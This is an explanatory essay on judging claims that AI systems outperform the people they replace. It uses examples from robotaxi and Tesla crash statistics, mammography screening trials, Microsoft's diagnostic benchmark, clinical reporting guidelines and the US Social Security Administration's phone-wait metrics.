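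Koopman also suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since the new version might be worse. This is practical, at least for injuries, because a serious deterioration would show up within weeks. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, and in 5 million miles average drivers would have about 19 injury crashes, while Waymo, at its current rate, would have about 3.

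Waymo's record on deaths is less clear. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. On this measure Waymo looks worse than people, although it was not directly responsible for either crash. But if its cars were as deadly as the average driver, two or more deaths over that distance would happen about 47% of the time. The comparison also repeats the error of counting each of a company's crashed vehicles but using a national total that counts each event, in this case each death, only once. Raifman and Koopman both accepted that Waymo had driven too few miles to support a conclusion, and Koopman estimated that a clear one would take around 2 billion miles.

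Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that safety claims should include information about the remote workers who help self-driving cars in confusing situations. Waymo's crash rate measures the software and these workers together. That is fair for a passenger, who gets both, but it doesn't show how safe the software would be if a company cut its remote staff.

Zipper's last argument was that convenient robotaxis could increase total driving, so deaths might not fall even if each trip became safer. At Waymo's current crash rates, injury crashes would increase only if robotaxis drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. That seems unlikely, but a system with a smaller safety advantage could increase crashes with much less additional driving.

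The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* called Zipper's conclusion "completely wrong". The evidence supports The Argument on injury crashes in the cities Waymo serves, more clearly now than in January. Zipper is still right to be cautious about deaths, and Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Neither side's case applies to other companies. Tesla's comparison of its cars with human drivers, for example, has its own problems.

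### Outcomes that nobody sees

Car crashes are easy to see, but in many other jobs the outcome is visible only if a person made a particular decision. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it lends her the money. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the labels needed to judge the decisions exist only for a selected group.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and its loan officers approve 600, of whom 30, or 5%, fail to repay. The bank then tests new software on the same 1,000 applications. The software also approves 600, but the officers had approved only 500 of those. Of those 500, 15 failed to repay. The other 100 never got a loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The software's failure rate could be anywhere from 2.5%, if all of them had repaid, to 19.2%, if none had. It is lower than the officers' rate only if fewer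 than 15 of the 100 would have failed to repay.

The missing 100 might not have behaved like the 500, because the officers may have refused them for reasons that aren't in the file, such as an applicant mentioning that his employer was about to close.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial. A released defendant may fail to appear in court, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared. The researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others despite seeing similar defendants.

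The same method would work at the bank if it assigned applications to its officers at random. Suppose a lenient officer approves 700 out of 1,000 applicants and a strict one approves 600. Researchers would take the lenient officer's 700 borrowers, have the software reject the 100 it rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 600 with the strict officer's 600. All 700 received loans, so no outcomes are missing. For bail, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates come from simulated policies, so they don't show what judges would do with an algorithm's advice.

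The method needs several decision-makers who differ in strictness and get similar cases. It can't test whether the software is right about people whom even the most lenient officer would refuse. The bank could check by lending to a small random sample of them, but this would cost money and might leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay.

The benefits office has an easier task than the bank. An examiner can usually reopen a refused claim and work out from the evidence whether the claimant was entitled to the money, whereas the bank has to predict what someone would have done. A duty to publish comparisons could therefore be stricter for organisations that apply rules to known facts than for those that make predictions.

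### Before the staff leave

Once the clerks have gone, the office can't ask them to decide new claims, and their old files may not show everything they knew. The cheapest precaution is to have an independent examiner check a random sample of their decisions before the AI replaces them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues similarly recommend that companies and others evaluating driverless cars publish their baselines before the cars have driven many miles, so that experts can criticise the method and nobody can choose a baseline after seeing which one looks best.

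The main drawback of measuring beforehand is that the work may change. If a recession brings in thousands of self-employed claimants with complicated incomes, software may make more mistakes than the clerks did the year before, even though the clerks would have done no better with the same claims.

An office can compare clerks and software on the same claims by running both in parallel for a few months. This works only if the clerks don't see the software's answer before they give their own. The office has to pay for both, and clerks who know they are about to lose their jobs may not work as they usually would.

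The office could also keep a few clerks and send them a random 5% of claims. Random assignment gives the clerks and the software the same mix of claims, and the comparison stays up to date as claims change. But if the software is clearly better, the claimants who get a clerk are worse off. With 100,000 claims a year, the clerks would handle 5,000 and make about 130 more mistakes than the software would have. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 950 clerk decisions, which the clerks would reach in about ten weeks, so the office wouldn't need to continue for the full year. After a few years, the remaining clerks may also be out of practice or unusually experienced, and would then no longer represent the staff the office used to have.

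### How many cases it takes

Smaller differences need far more cases. Suppose the software's true error rate is 5.0% instead of 3.0%. The gap of 0.6 percentage points sounds trivial, but it amounts to 600 wrong decisions a year. The usual formula for the number of cases needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With rates of 0.056 and 0.050, the first part is about 7.85, the part in square brackets is about 0.100, and the squared difference is 0.000036. The result is about 22,000 audited cases on each side.

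This number is so large because halving the gap roughly quadruples the cases needed. At 20 minutes per audit, checking 44,000 decisions would take eight or nine people a year. A clerk team that handled 5,000 claims a year would need more than four years to produce its share of 22,000. A deployer with too few cases should say that the comparison was inconclusive, not that the software is as good as the staff.

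Parallel running can greatly reduce auditors' work when each decision is a simple yes or no with one right answer. If clerk and software agree on a claim, they are both right or both wrong, so the claim doesn't affect the difference between their error rates, and auditors need to check only the disagreements. Suppose clerks and software both get the same 3.0% of claims wrong, clerks alone get another 2.6% wrong, and software alone gets another 2.0% wrong. The error rates are still 5.6% and 5.0%, but the office could detect the difference with about 10,000 claims, of which auditors would have to check only about 460.

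That shortcut shows which side makes fewer mistakes, but not how many either makes, because nobody has checked the claims that both got wrong. To publish error rates, the office would also have to audit a random sample of the claims on which the two sides agreed. Auditing 2,000 of those would be enough to estimate each rate to within about one percentage point.

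## How clinical research compares AI with clinicians

Medicine has the most developed rules for reporting how software compares with people. Researchers extended to AI the rules they had already agreed on for reporting trials of drugs and diagnostic tests. They also describe errors in more detail than the hypothetical benefits office, which reported a single error rate, and that detail can affect whether a system counts as better than the people it replaces.

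### Missed disease and false alarms

To count a radiologist's mistakes, researchers need a reference standard, which is a method for finding out which patients were really ill. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, counted a woman as having cancer if a laboratory confirmed it from her tissue, and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. Without the long follow-up, researchers would never learn about the cancers that everyone missed, because doctors don't take tissue samples from women whose scans look normal.

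Sensitivity is the share of ill people that a test finds, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. In the invented example below, radiologists and software each read the mammograms of the same 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer.

| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 75 | 85 |
| Cancers missed | 25 | 15 |
| Healthy women recalled for more tests | 198 | 396 |
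| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 98% | 96% |
| All mistakes | 223 | 411 |

The software finds 10 more cancers than the radiologists but recalls 198 more healthy women, or about 20 for each extra cancer. A hospital should prefer the software if it would accept more than about 20 unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer, and should otherwise keep the radiologists. The data don't determine how many recalls are acceptable. A single error rate counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so on that measure the software looks almost twice as bad as the radiologists.

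The result also depends on the case mix. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, the same sensitivities and specificities would mean 89 mistakes by the radiologists and 73 by the software.

Software of this kind usually gives each scan a score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which it recalls a patient. A lower cut-off finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. The Danish researchers tried two cut-offs. One gave the software the same sensitivity as the average radiologist who read the scans first, and the other gave it the same specificity. When one measure is equal, we can compare the other without deciding how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

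### What the Swedish trial replaced

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest evidence so far on AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

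In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in European screening programmes. In the other group, AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

An interim analysis found that this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The saving follows almost directly from the design, because the software sent about 90% of mammograms to a single radiologist, as *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes. Each mammogram therefore needed about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2. The software replaced most second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers,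 the first author, said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

With AI support, radiologists detected 338 of 420 cancers at screening, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without it, they detected 262 of 355, or 73.8%. If AI support made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with a higher rate of false alarms.

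The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The rate per woman was 12% lower with AI, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. ecancer, republishing The Lancet's announcement, reported the 12% as a reduction, without qualification. By the formula in the previous section, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference that small.

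The reported sensitivity without AI, 73.8%, is probably too high. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. AI-supported radiologists found 76 more at screening, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably cancers that women in the control group also had and nobody noticed within two years. The reference standard counts those women as healthy, so missing their cancers does not lower the sensitivity figure.

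This result seems to favor AI, and many women will benefit because radiologists caught their cancers earlier. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating them has no benefit. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many of the detected cancers were of this kind.

A hospital that used the same system in the same way could truthfully say that, in a large trial, radiologists with this software found 81% of cancers, compared with 74% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. It could not say that software reads mammograms better than radiologists do, because MASAI never tested the software without a radiologist. It also could not present the 81% as its own result. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, who may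 use the software differently from beginners.

### Software that reads alone

Some studies have tested AI without a radiologist. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which radiologists and AI read the same mammograms. When AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the pair found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, with a plausible range of 7% fewer to 4% more. Both arrangements were no worse than normal practice by the trial's criteria.

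This is much closer to what a hospital would need if it wanted to stop using radiologists for screening. The hospital could say that software alone had found about as many cancers as two radiologists, but it would also have to give the recall rate, because software can find more cancers just by recalling more women.

A disclosure would also have to state how many radiologists the software was compared with. In the Danish study, the first radiologist to read each scan had a sensitivity of 63.7%, while two radiologists, with a further opinion when they disagreed, reached 73.9%. Their specificities were almost the same. A system with the same specificity and a sensitivity of 68% would therefore do better than one radiologist but worse than the double reading that women receive.

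*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study into a single figure for cancer detection, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. In Korea, for instance, one radiologist normally reads each scan, and detection rose by 13.8% when that radiologist had AI support. That result is weak evidence of how AI would affect detection in a country where two radiologists read each scan.

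The setting in which clinicians work can affect a comparison with AI as much as the number of clinicians does. *ESR Essentials*, which sets out the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, cites a review of sixteen studies. AI clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a set of scans for research, but did only about as well as radiologists' original readings in real screening programmes. Radiologists may do worse in reader studies because they take less care when no patient depends on the answer, or because the mix of scans is unusual. This gives hospitals another reason to be wary of a supplier's human baseline.

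### Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft researchers Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested their system, MAI-DxO, on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes them to teach doctors about hard diagnoses. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about 80% of the cases, while experienced doctors managed 20%.

The doctor or AI system started with a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the full case file answered, making up plausible results for any test the file didn't cover. Another model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct because the patient's treatment would have been largely the same as with the true diagnosis. When Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 of these grades, they disagreed with five, and thought four of those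 were too low.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and another who looks for cheaper tests. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly and spent an average of $2,396 per case on tests and visits. A more expensive version diagnosed 85.5% correctly. The 21 human doctors averaged 19.9% at $2,963 per case, and the best of them got 41%.

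The doctors were all generalists, seventeen in primary care and four in hospitals. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They had good reason, because the original cases are online and a search could have revealed the answer. But the human baseline therefore describes a general practitioner who faces a rare disease with no reference material and no colleague to ask. The benefits office would get a similar result if it tested its clerks on its hardest claims without their rulebook.

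In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual doctors or with a hospital team. For a hospital, the answer depends on what the software would replace. If patients would otherwise see a lone doctor in a remote clinic, the generalist is a reasonable baseline, though she should have her usual reference material.

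The doctors were scored on only the 56 most recent cases, and the AI on all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap between their scores, because the AI tended to do even better on those 56.

A more serious problem is that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study can't measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone with a cough might do well on these cases but raise many false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

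From this result, a hospital can say that the system solved four times as many difficult published cases as generalists who worked without their usual aids. It can't claim that the system is four times as accurate as its own doctors, or even that it is more accurate with ordinary patients. Models newer than o3 would probably score higher, but the baseline would still be unrealistic.

### Four reporting guidelines

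Researchers have agreed on several checklists that make such differences visible. Each covers a different kind of study, and some require more detail than others about the clinicians in the comparison.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials such as MASAI. It adds 14 items to CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should explain the software's role, such as replacing clinicians' decisions, assisting with them or settling disagreements. They should also name the version they tested and explain how its output affected decisions. Where relevant, they should describe the information available to the comparison group in the same way as the software's inputs. For example, if a blurred scan could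 hinder a radiologist as well as the software, they should report how both groups dealt with poor scans.

The general CONSORT items also require researchers to state the outcomes they chose in advance and explain any later changes. Under an AI-specific item, they should analyse the software's errors or say why they did not. Liu and colleagues included it because software can make errors that are hard to foresee, and a hospital system may repeat them on a large scale.

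DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the stage before a large trial, when a hospital first tries software on a small number of patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) write in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that it deals with AI "supporting, rather than replacing human intelligence". Researchers should describe current standard practice, report significant errors, and say how often and why clinicians disagreed with the software. They need to give results for a comparison group only if they have one, since early studies are usually too small to show which group performs better. A hospital that wanted to replace its radiologists would fall outside the guideline's scope, although it could still use the checklist.

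*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older checklist. Researchers should describe and justify their reference standard, and say whether the people who applied it could see the software's answers, since that might have tempted them to agree. They should also say whether disease was as common in their data as it would be among the intended patients, which would have exposed the main weakness of Microsoft's cases. None of the 40 items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* specifically requires a human comparator, so a study could comply without testing any doctors.

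*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items for reporting studies of models that estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. The item on comparisons concerns other models, not clinicians. Under other items, which are more useful to a deployer, researchers should report performance in important groups of patients, such as different ethnic groups, and any differences in performance they examined between hospitals. A model can perform well on average but badly at a particular hospital.

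The guidelines govern how researchers report a study and don't set a minimum accuracy for the system. Journals can enforce them by refusing papers that don't comply, but they don't bind hospitals that deploy a system. A hospital could install screening software, stop second readings and never publish anything without breaking any of the four guidelines.

### How closely researchers follow them

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, checked 65 trials against the CONSORT-AI checklist, all published after it came out. The median trial complied with 90% of the items, counting items that didn't apply as met. This is a good result for a checklist that only three of the 52 journals that published the trials recommended or required.

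But most trials left out some of the most important details. Only 20% met the item on stating the software's version, so in most cases a hospital couldn't tell whether it was buying the version researchers had tested. Only 31% met the item on access to the full trial protocol, which readers need in order to check whether researchers changed their outcomes after seeing the results. Trials that said they used CONSORT-AI had median compliance of 96%, compared with 84% for those that mentioned no guideline. The checklist may have helped, although researchers who choose to use one are probably more careful anyway.

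Martindale and colleagues also classified the software by how much human oversight it had, and judged none of it fully automated. Much of the best clinical evidence is therefore about people working with software rather than software that has replaced them.

Early studies seem to report less. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well*, applied the DECIDE-AI reporting checklist to 19 studies of software for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The studies covered 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. About half of the studies came out before the checklist existed, so the 30% figure is better evidence of researchers' habits than of whether DECIDE-AI works.

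It is too early to judge STARD-AI's effect on reporting. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes that reports of diagnostic accuracy studies became more complete after the original STARD guideline in 2003. Some improvement is therefore likely if journals adopt STARD-AI.

### What other deployers could borrow

Deployers could adopt four practices from clinical research without running a trial. The easiest is to describe the comparator, which takes only a few sentences. A hospital should say whether it compared the software with one radiologist or two, whether they were specialists, what aids they had, and whether a person still checks the software's work. These details would prevent readers from mistaking MASAI for a test of AI against radiologists, or MAI-DxO for a test against a hospital.

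A deployer could also choose its main outcome before the switch and file it with a regulator or publish it. In MASAI, for example, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman, a far more impressive figure than the uncertain 12% fall in interval cancers. But the researchers had chosen interval cancers as the main outcome beforehand, so they had to report that result whatever it was. The benefits office might similarly commit to counting wrong refusals. If the software then turned out to be faster but wrongly refused more people, the office couldn't report only its speed.

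Reporting failures by type is probably the most valuable of the four. Suppose the office's clerks wrongly refused 2,000 claims a year and wrongly paid 3,600, while the software wrongly refuses 2,500 and wrongly pays 500. The total error rate falls from 5.6% to 3.0%, but 500 more people a year are refused money they are entitled to. STARD-AI already recommends that researchers tabulate a test's results against the reference standard. An office could similarly publish four counts each for its staff and its software: claims rightly paid, wrongly paid, rightly refused and wrongly refused. Recipients could then decide how much each kind of mistake matters. The office would first have to define the mistakes, as suppliers of medical software had already learned to do from the Pieces Technologies settlement.

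Re-measuring performance locally is the hardest part. Vasey and colleagues warn that a system's performance can change considerably if a hospital's patients differ even slightly from those it was trained on. Software updates can also change performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of a mammography system, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the highest score determines which mammograms a second radiologist reads, so a hospital that installed this apparent improvement would be using a somewhat different screening method from the one in the trial.

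Health services have shown that they can measure performance again after introducing AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when Danish screening introduced AI, cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Neither study randomly assigned women to AI, so other differences may explain part of the gains, but both describe ordinary practice rather than a trial.

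A single hospital would struggle to detect an increase as large as MASAI's, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. To have a good chance, it would need to screen about 45,000 women before the change and as many after. If it screened 20,000 a year, each period would last more than two years, unless it pooled its results with other hospitals using the same version. It could also run a new version on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes it already knows, which would take days. That would catch a serious fault before any patient was affected, though it wouldn't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

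## How a comparison can be made to mislead

The invented benefits office reported that its clerks got 5.6% of claims wrong and that its software gets 3.0% wrong. Both figures can be correct even if the office now makes more mistakes than before.

Suppose the clerks decided 80,000 simple claims a year and got 2% wrong, and decided 20,000 hard claims and got 20% wrong. The office then gives the software only the simple claims and keeps enough clerks to decide the hard ones, which they do just as well as before.

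| | Claims a year | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 80,000 | 1,600 (2%) | 2,400 (3.0%, software) |
| Hard claims | 20,000 | 4,000 (20%) | 4,000 (20%, clerks) |
| Whole office | 100,000 | 5,600 (5.6%) | 6,400 (6.4%) |

The published comparison is misleading because the clerks' 5.6% error rate includes hard claims and the software's 3.0% doesn't. The figures suggest that errors have almost halved, but on the same simple claims, the software makes three mistakes for every two the clerks made. The office's total error rate has risen from 5.6% to 6.4%, so 800 more people a year get a wrong decision.

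The split also makes the remaining clerks look worse than they are. Their error rate is now 20%, nearly seven times the software's, only because they no longer decide simple claims. A manager who saw only the two error rates might give the hard claims to the software too.

The office could still make fewer mistakes overall. Clerks with fewer claims can spend longer on each, and if this cut their error rate on hard claims to below 16%, the office would make fewer than 5,600 mistakes in total. That improvement would show up in the error rate for the whole office but not in the software's own rate.

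Publishing separate results for simple and hard claims solves most of the problem, as long as the office sorts old and new claims in the same way. This is harder if the software does the sorting, for example by handing off every claim it is unsure about, because nobody sorted the clerks' old claims that way. The office can then run the old claims through the software and check how often the clerks were wrong on the ones the software would have kept.

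### Tesla's "10x safer"

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was "10x safer", and the chair of its board repeated the claim in November. Reuters examined the number in a May 2026 investigation, which Carrier Management republished.

Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off. For other drivers, it counted every crash in which a vehicle was towed, including the many in which no airbag went off. If airbags go off in a third of towed-vehicle crashes, a fleet that crashes as often as other drivers would appear to crash a third as often.

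According to Tesla's figures, cars using its driver-assistance systems went about ten times farther between crashes than the average driver. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups and found that the Teslas went about three times farther. Two other researchers checked his calculations and agreed with them. Benedetti warned that this didn't mean Full Self-Driving was three times safer, because Tesla's method had other flaws.

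Tesla chose the towing data after considering three federal databases. One covers all crashes reported to the police, but about 72% of those in 2023 damaged only property. Another covers only fatal crashes. The towing database lies between them, and Tesla considers it the closest match for the crashes its cars record. These are reasonable grounds for choosing the database, but these reasons don't explain why Tesla included crashes in which no airbags went off, which the database would have let it exclude. Tesla also points out, as Waymo does, that many crashes go unreported, though this probably matters less for crashes that need a tow truck than for scraped bumpers.

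The cars differ too. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and American vehicles 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic emergency braking and similar features. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman compared the two groups using Tesla's own figures from November 2025. On highways, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times the 1.5 million for the average American vehicle. But Teslas that people drove themselves, with modern safety features on, went 5 million miles, so FSD's advantage over them was only 1.8 times. Tesla's later figures, which cover all roads in the year to February 2026 and are reproduced in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data*, show an advantage of 8 times over the national average and about 2.4 times over manually driven Teslas.

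Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. Federal rules require carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. But suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier, and the driver grabs the wheel, overcorrects and hits another barrier eight seconds later. Tesla would leave that crash out of FSD's total. If it added the crash to the total for manual driving instead, it would distort the comparison twice. A 30-second window can count too many crashes, since a car at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time and may crash for reasons unrelated to the software. Tesla could publish results for both windows so readers can see how much the choice matters.

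Some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's data, because its cars report crashes automatically and a crash can destroy the communication equipment. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. This can also happen when a person is driving, so it probably distorts the comparison between Teslas less than the comparison with federal data, which doesn't depend on a car's electronics.

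### Tesla's revised method

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot, an older system intended for highways, where crashes are rarer, from its safety comparison. It lowered its claim to seven times safer, but Reuters found in May 2026 that it was still comparing its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with other drivers' crashes in which a vehicle was towed.

Tesla has since published a much better comparison, *Article 39*, to support its application for European approval. It compares Teslas using FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves with the safety features on, separately for each of four types of road. The cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road.

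Comparing collision rates separately for highways and other roads removes a distortion like the one in the benefits office. In North America in 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Tesla estimates that average American drivers have a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, the extra highway driving would make FSD's overall collision rate about 17% lower than the manual rate even if the software made no difference.

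Tesla acknowledges that the comparison still doesn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and that these conditions may influence when drivers use FSD. If a driver switches FSD off in a snowstorm, some of her most dangerous miles count towards the manual record instead of FSD's. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of the 40% to 69% this explains. Before Tesla published these results, Koopman wrote that a comparison in the same conditions might even show FSD to be more dangerous.

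Tesla has compared people driving with FSD to people driving without it, much as MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI. Tesla hasn't measured how safe the software would be on its own.

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter, published by Markey's office (2026), they criticise the mismatched crashes, the older cars, the five-second window and the missing data. They want companies to disclose miles driven, the number of vehicles, crash severity, road type, operating conditions, and the data and method behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's figures or requested the data behind them, and requested written answers by 6 July.

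NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, and Tesla did not respond to a request for comment (Kirkham, 2026, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*). When Reuters had asked NHTSA about the claims a few weeks earlier, the regulator referred Reuters to the FTC, which declined to comment.

### When critics choose the baseline

Some of Tesla's critics say that its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, crash four times as often as human drivers. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) counts 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It compares this with Tesla's safety report, which gives the average driver a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

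But the two figures count different events. The 14 are all the crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA. In the latest five, two robotaxis reversed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, a third collided with a truck at 4 mph, a fourth was stationary when it and a bus collided, and the fifth hit a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla's European filing, by contrast, describes its low-severity collisions as events such as an airbag system coming close to firing, which touching a pole at 1 mph is very unlikely to cause. Critics have repeated Tesla's mistake in reverse by counting almost every crash for the machine and only harder impacts for people.

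If one in five of the 14 crashes was hard enough to count, the robotaxis had about three. Average drivers would have had about 3.5 over the same distance, so the fourfold difference would disappear.

This doesn't show that the robotaxis are safe. Tesla derived the 229,000-mile figure from its towing data, so the figure probably makes human drivers look worse than they are. If people go three times as far between such collisions, they would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, less than half the robotaxis' three. Even at that lower rate, chance would produce three or more collisions about one time in nine. Human safety monitors also rode in the cars for most of this period and presumably prevented some crashes. On the other hand, the mileage estimate starts from paid miles, so it may leave out driving between passengers and overstate the robotaxis' crash rate.

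Other critics get different answers by choosing other baselines. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the robotaxis' crash rate at nearly nine times the human rate if people crash every 500,000 miles, and about 3.5 times if they crash every 200,000 miles, a figure that includes unreported minor collisions. The lower ratio is fairer, though few estimates of human crashes would include a touch at 1 mph. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing its mileage and the severity of each crash, but it withholds the descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information.

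A crash count without mileage is even less informative. According to Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*, Tesla reported 207 crashes involving its driver-assistance systems in May 2026, the most in any month. Miles driven with FSD grew about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025, so the monthly total could reach a record even if the crash rate fell.

### Social Security's telephone line

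The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people. In August 2024 it moved its national telephone line to a new system with a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the fiscal year that ended that September, and almost 2.9 million a month in the next fiscal year.

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) main measure of its telephone service is the "average speed of answer". According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the agency counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

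In the 2025 fiscal year, 9.3 million callers to the Social Security Administration stayed on the line until an employee answered, waiting 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Another 23.8 million got a callback after an average of 109 minutes. The average for both groups is about 17 minutes if callback waits count as zero, close to the 15.9 the agency published, and about 95 minutes if they count in full. The larger figure may be too harsh, because waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than staying on hold, but it is more useful to a caller who wants to know when she will speak to someone.

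Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service. Some callers hung up, some got a busy message, and some asked for a callback that the agency cancelled at the end of the day.

The agency had used the average speed of answer as a performance goal before it expanded automation, but it changed which other figures it published. In the spring of 2025 its website showed how long callbacks took. In July the agency removed that figure and most others, leaving the average speed of answer, the number of people served, the share of calls answered within certain times, and the number and share of calls handled by automation. The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told members of Congress that callers who saw a wait of an hour and a half would "be discouraged and not call", according to an article republished by Senator Warren's office (2025). Some probably would, but others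 might have used the figure to choose a quieter time to call.

Average speed of answer can improve without anyone waiting less. Suppose callers who stay on the line always wait an hour, and callers who take callbacks are counted as waiting zero minutes. If half of all callers stay on the line, the average is 30 minutes. If only a quarter do, it falls to 15.

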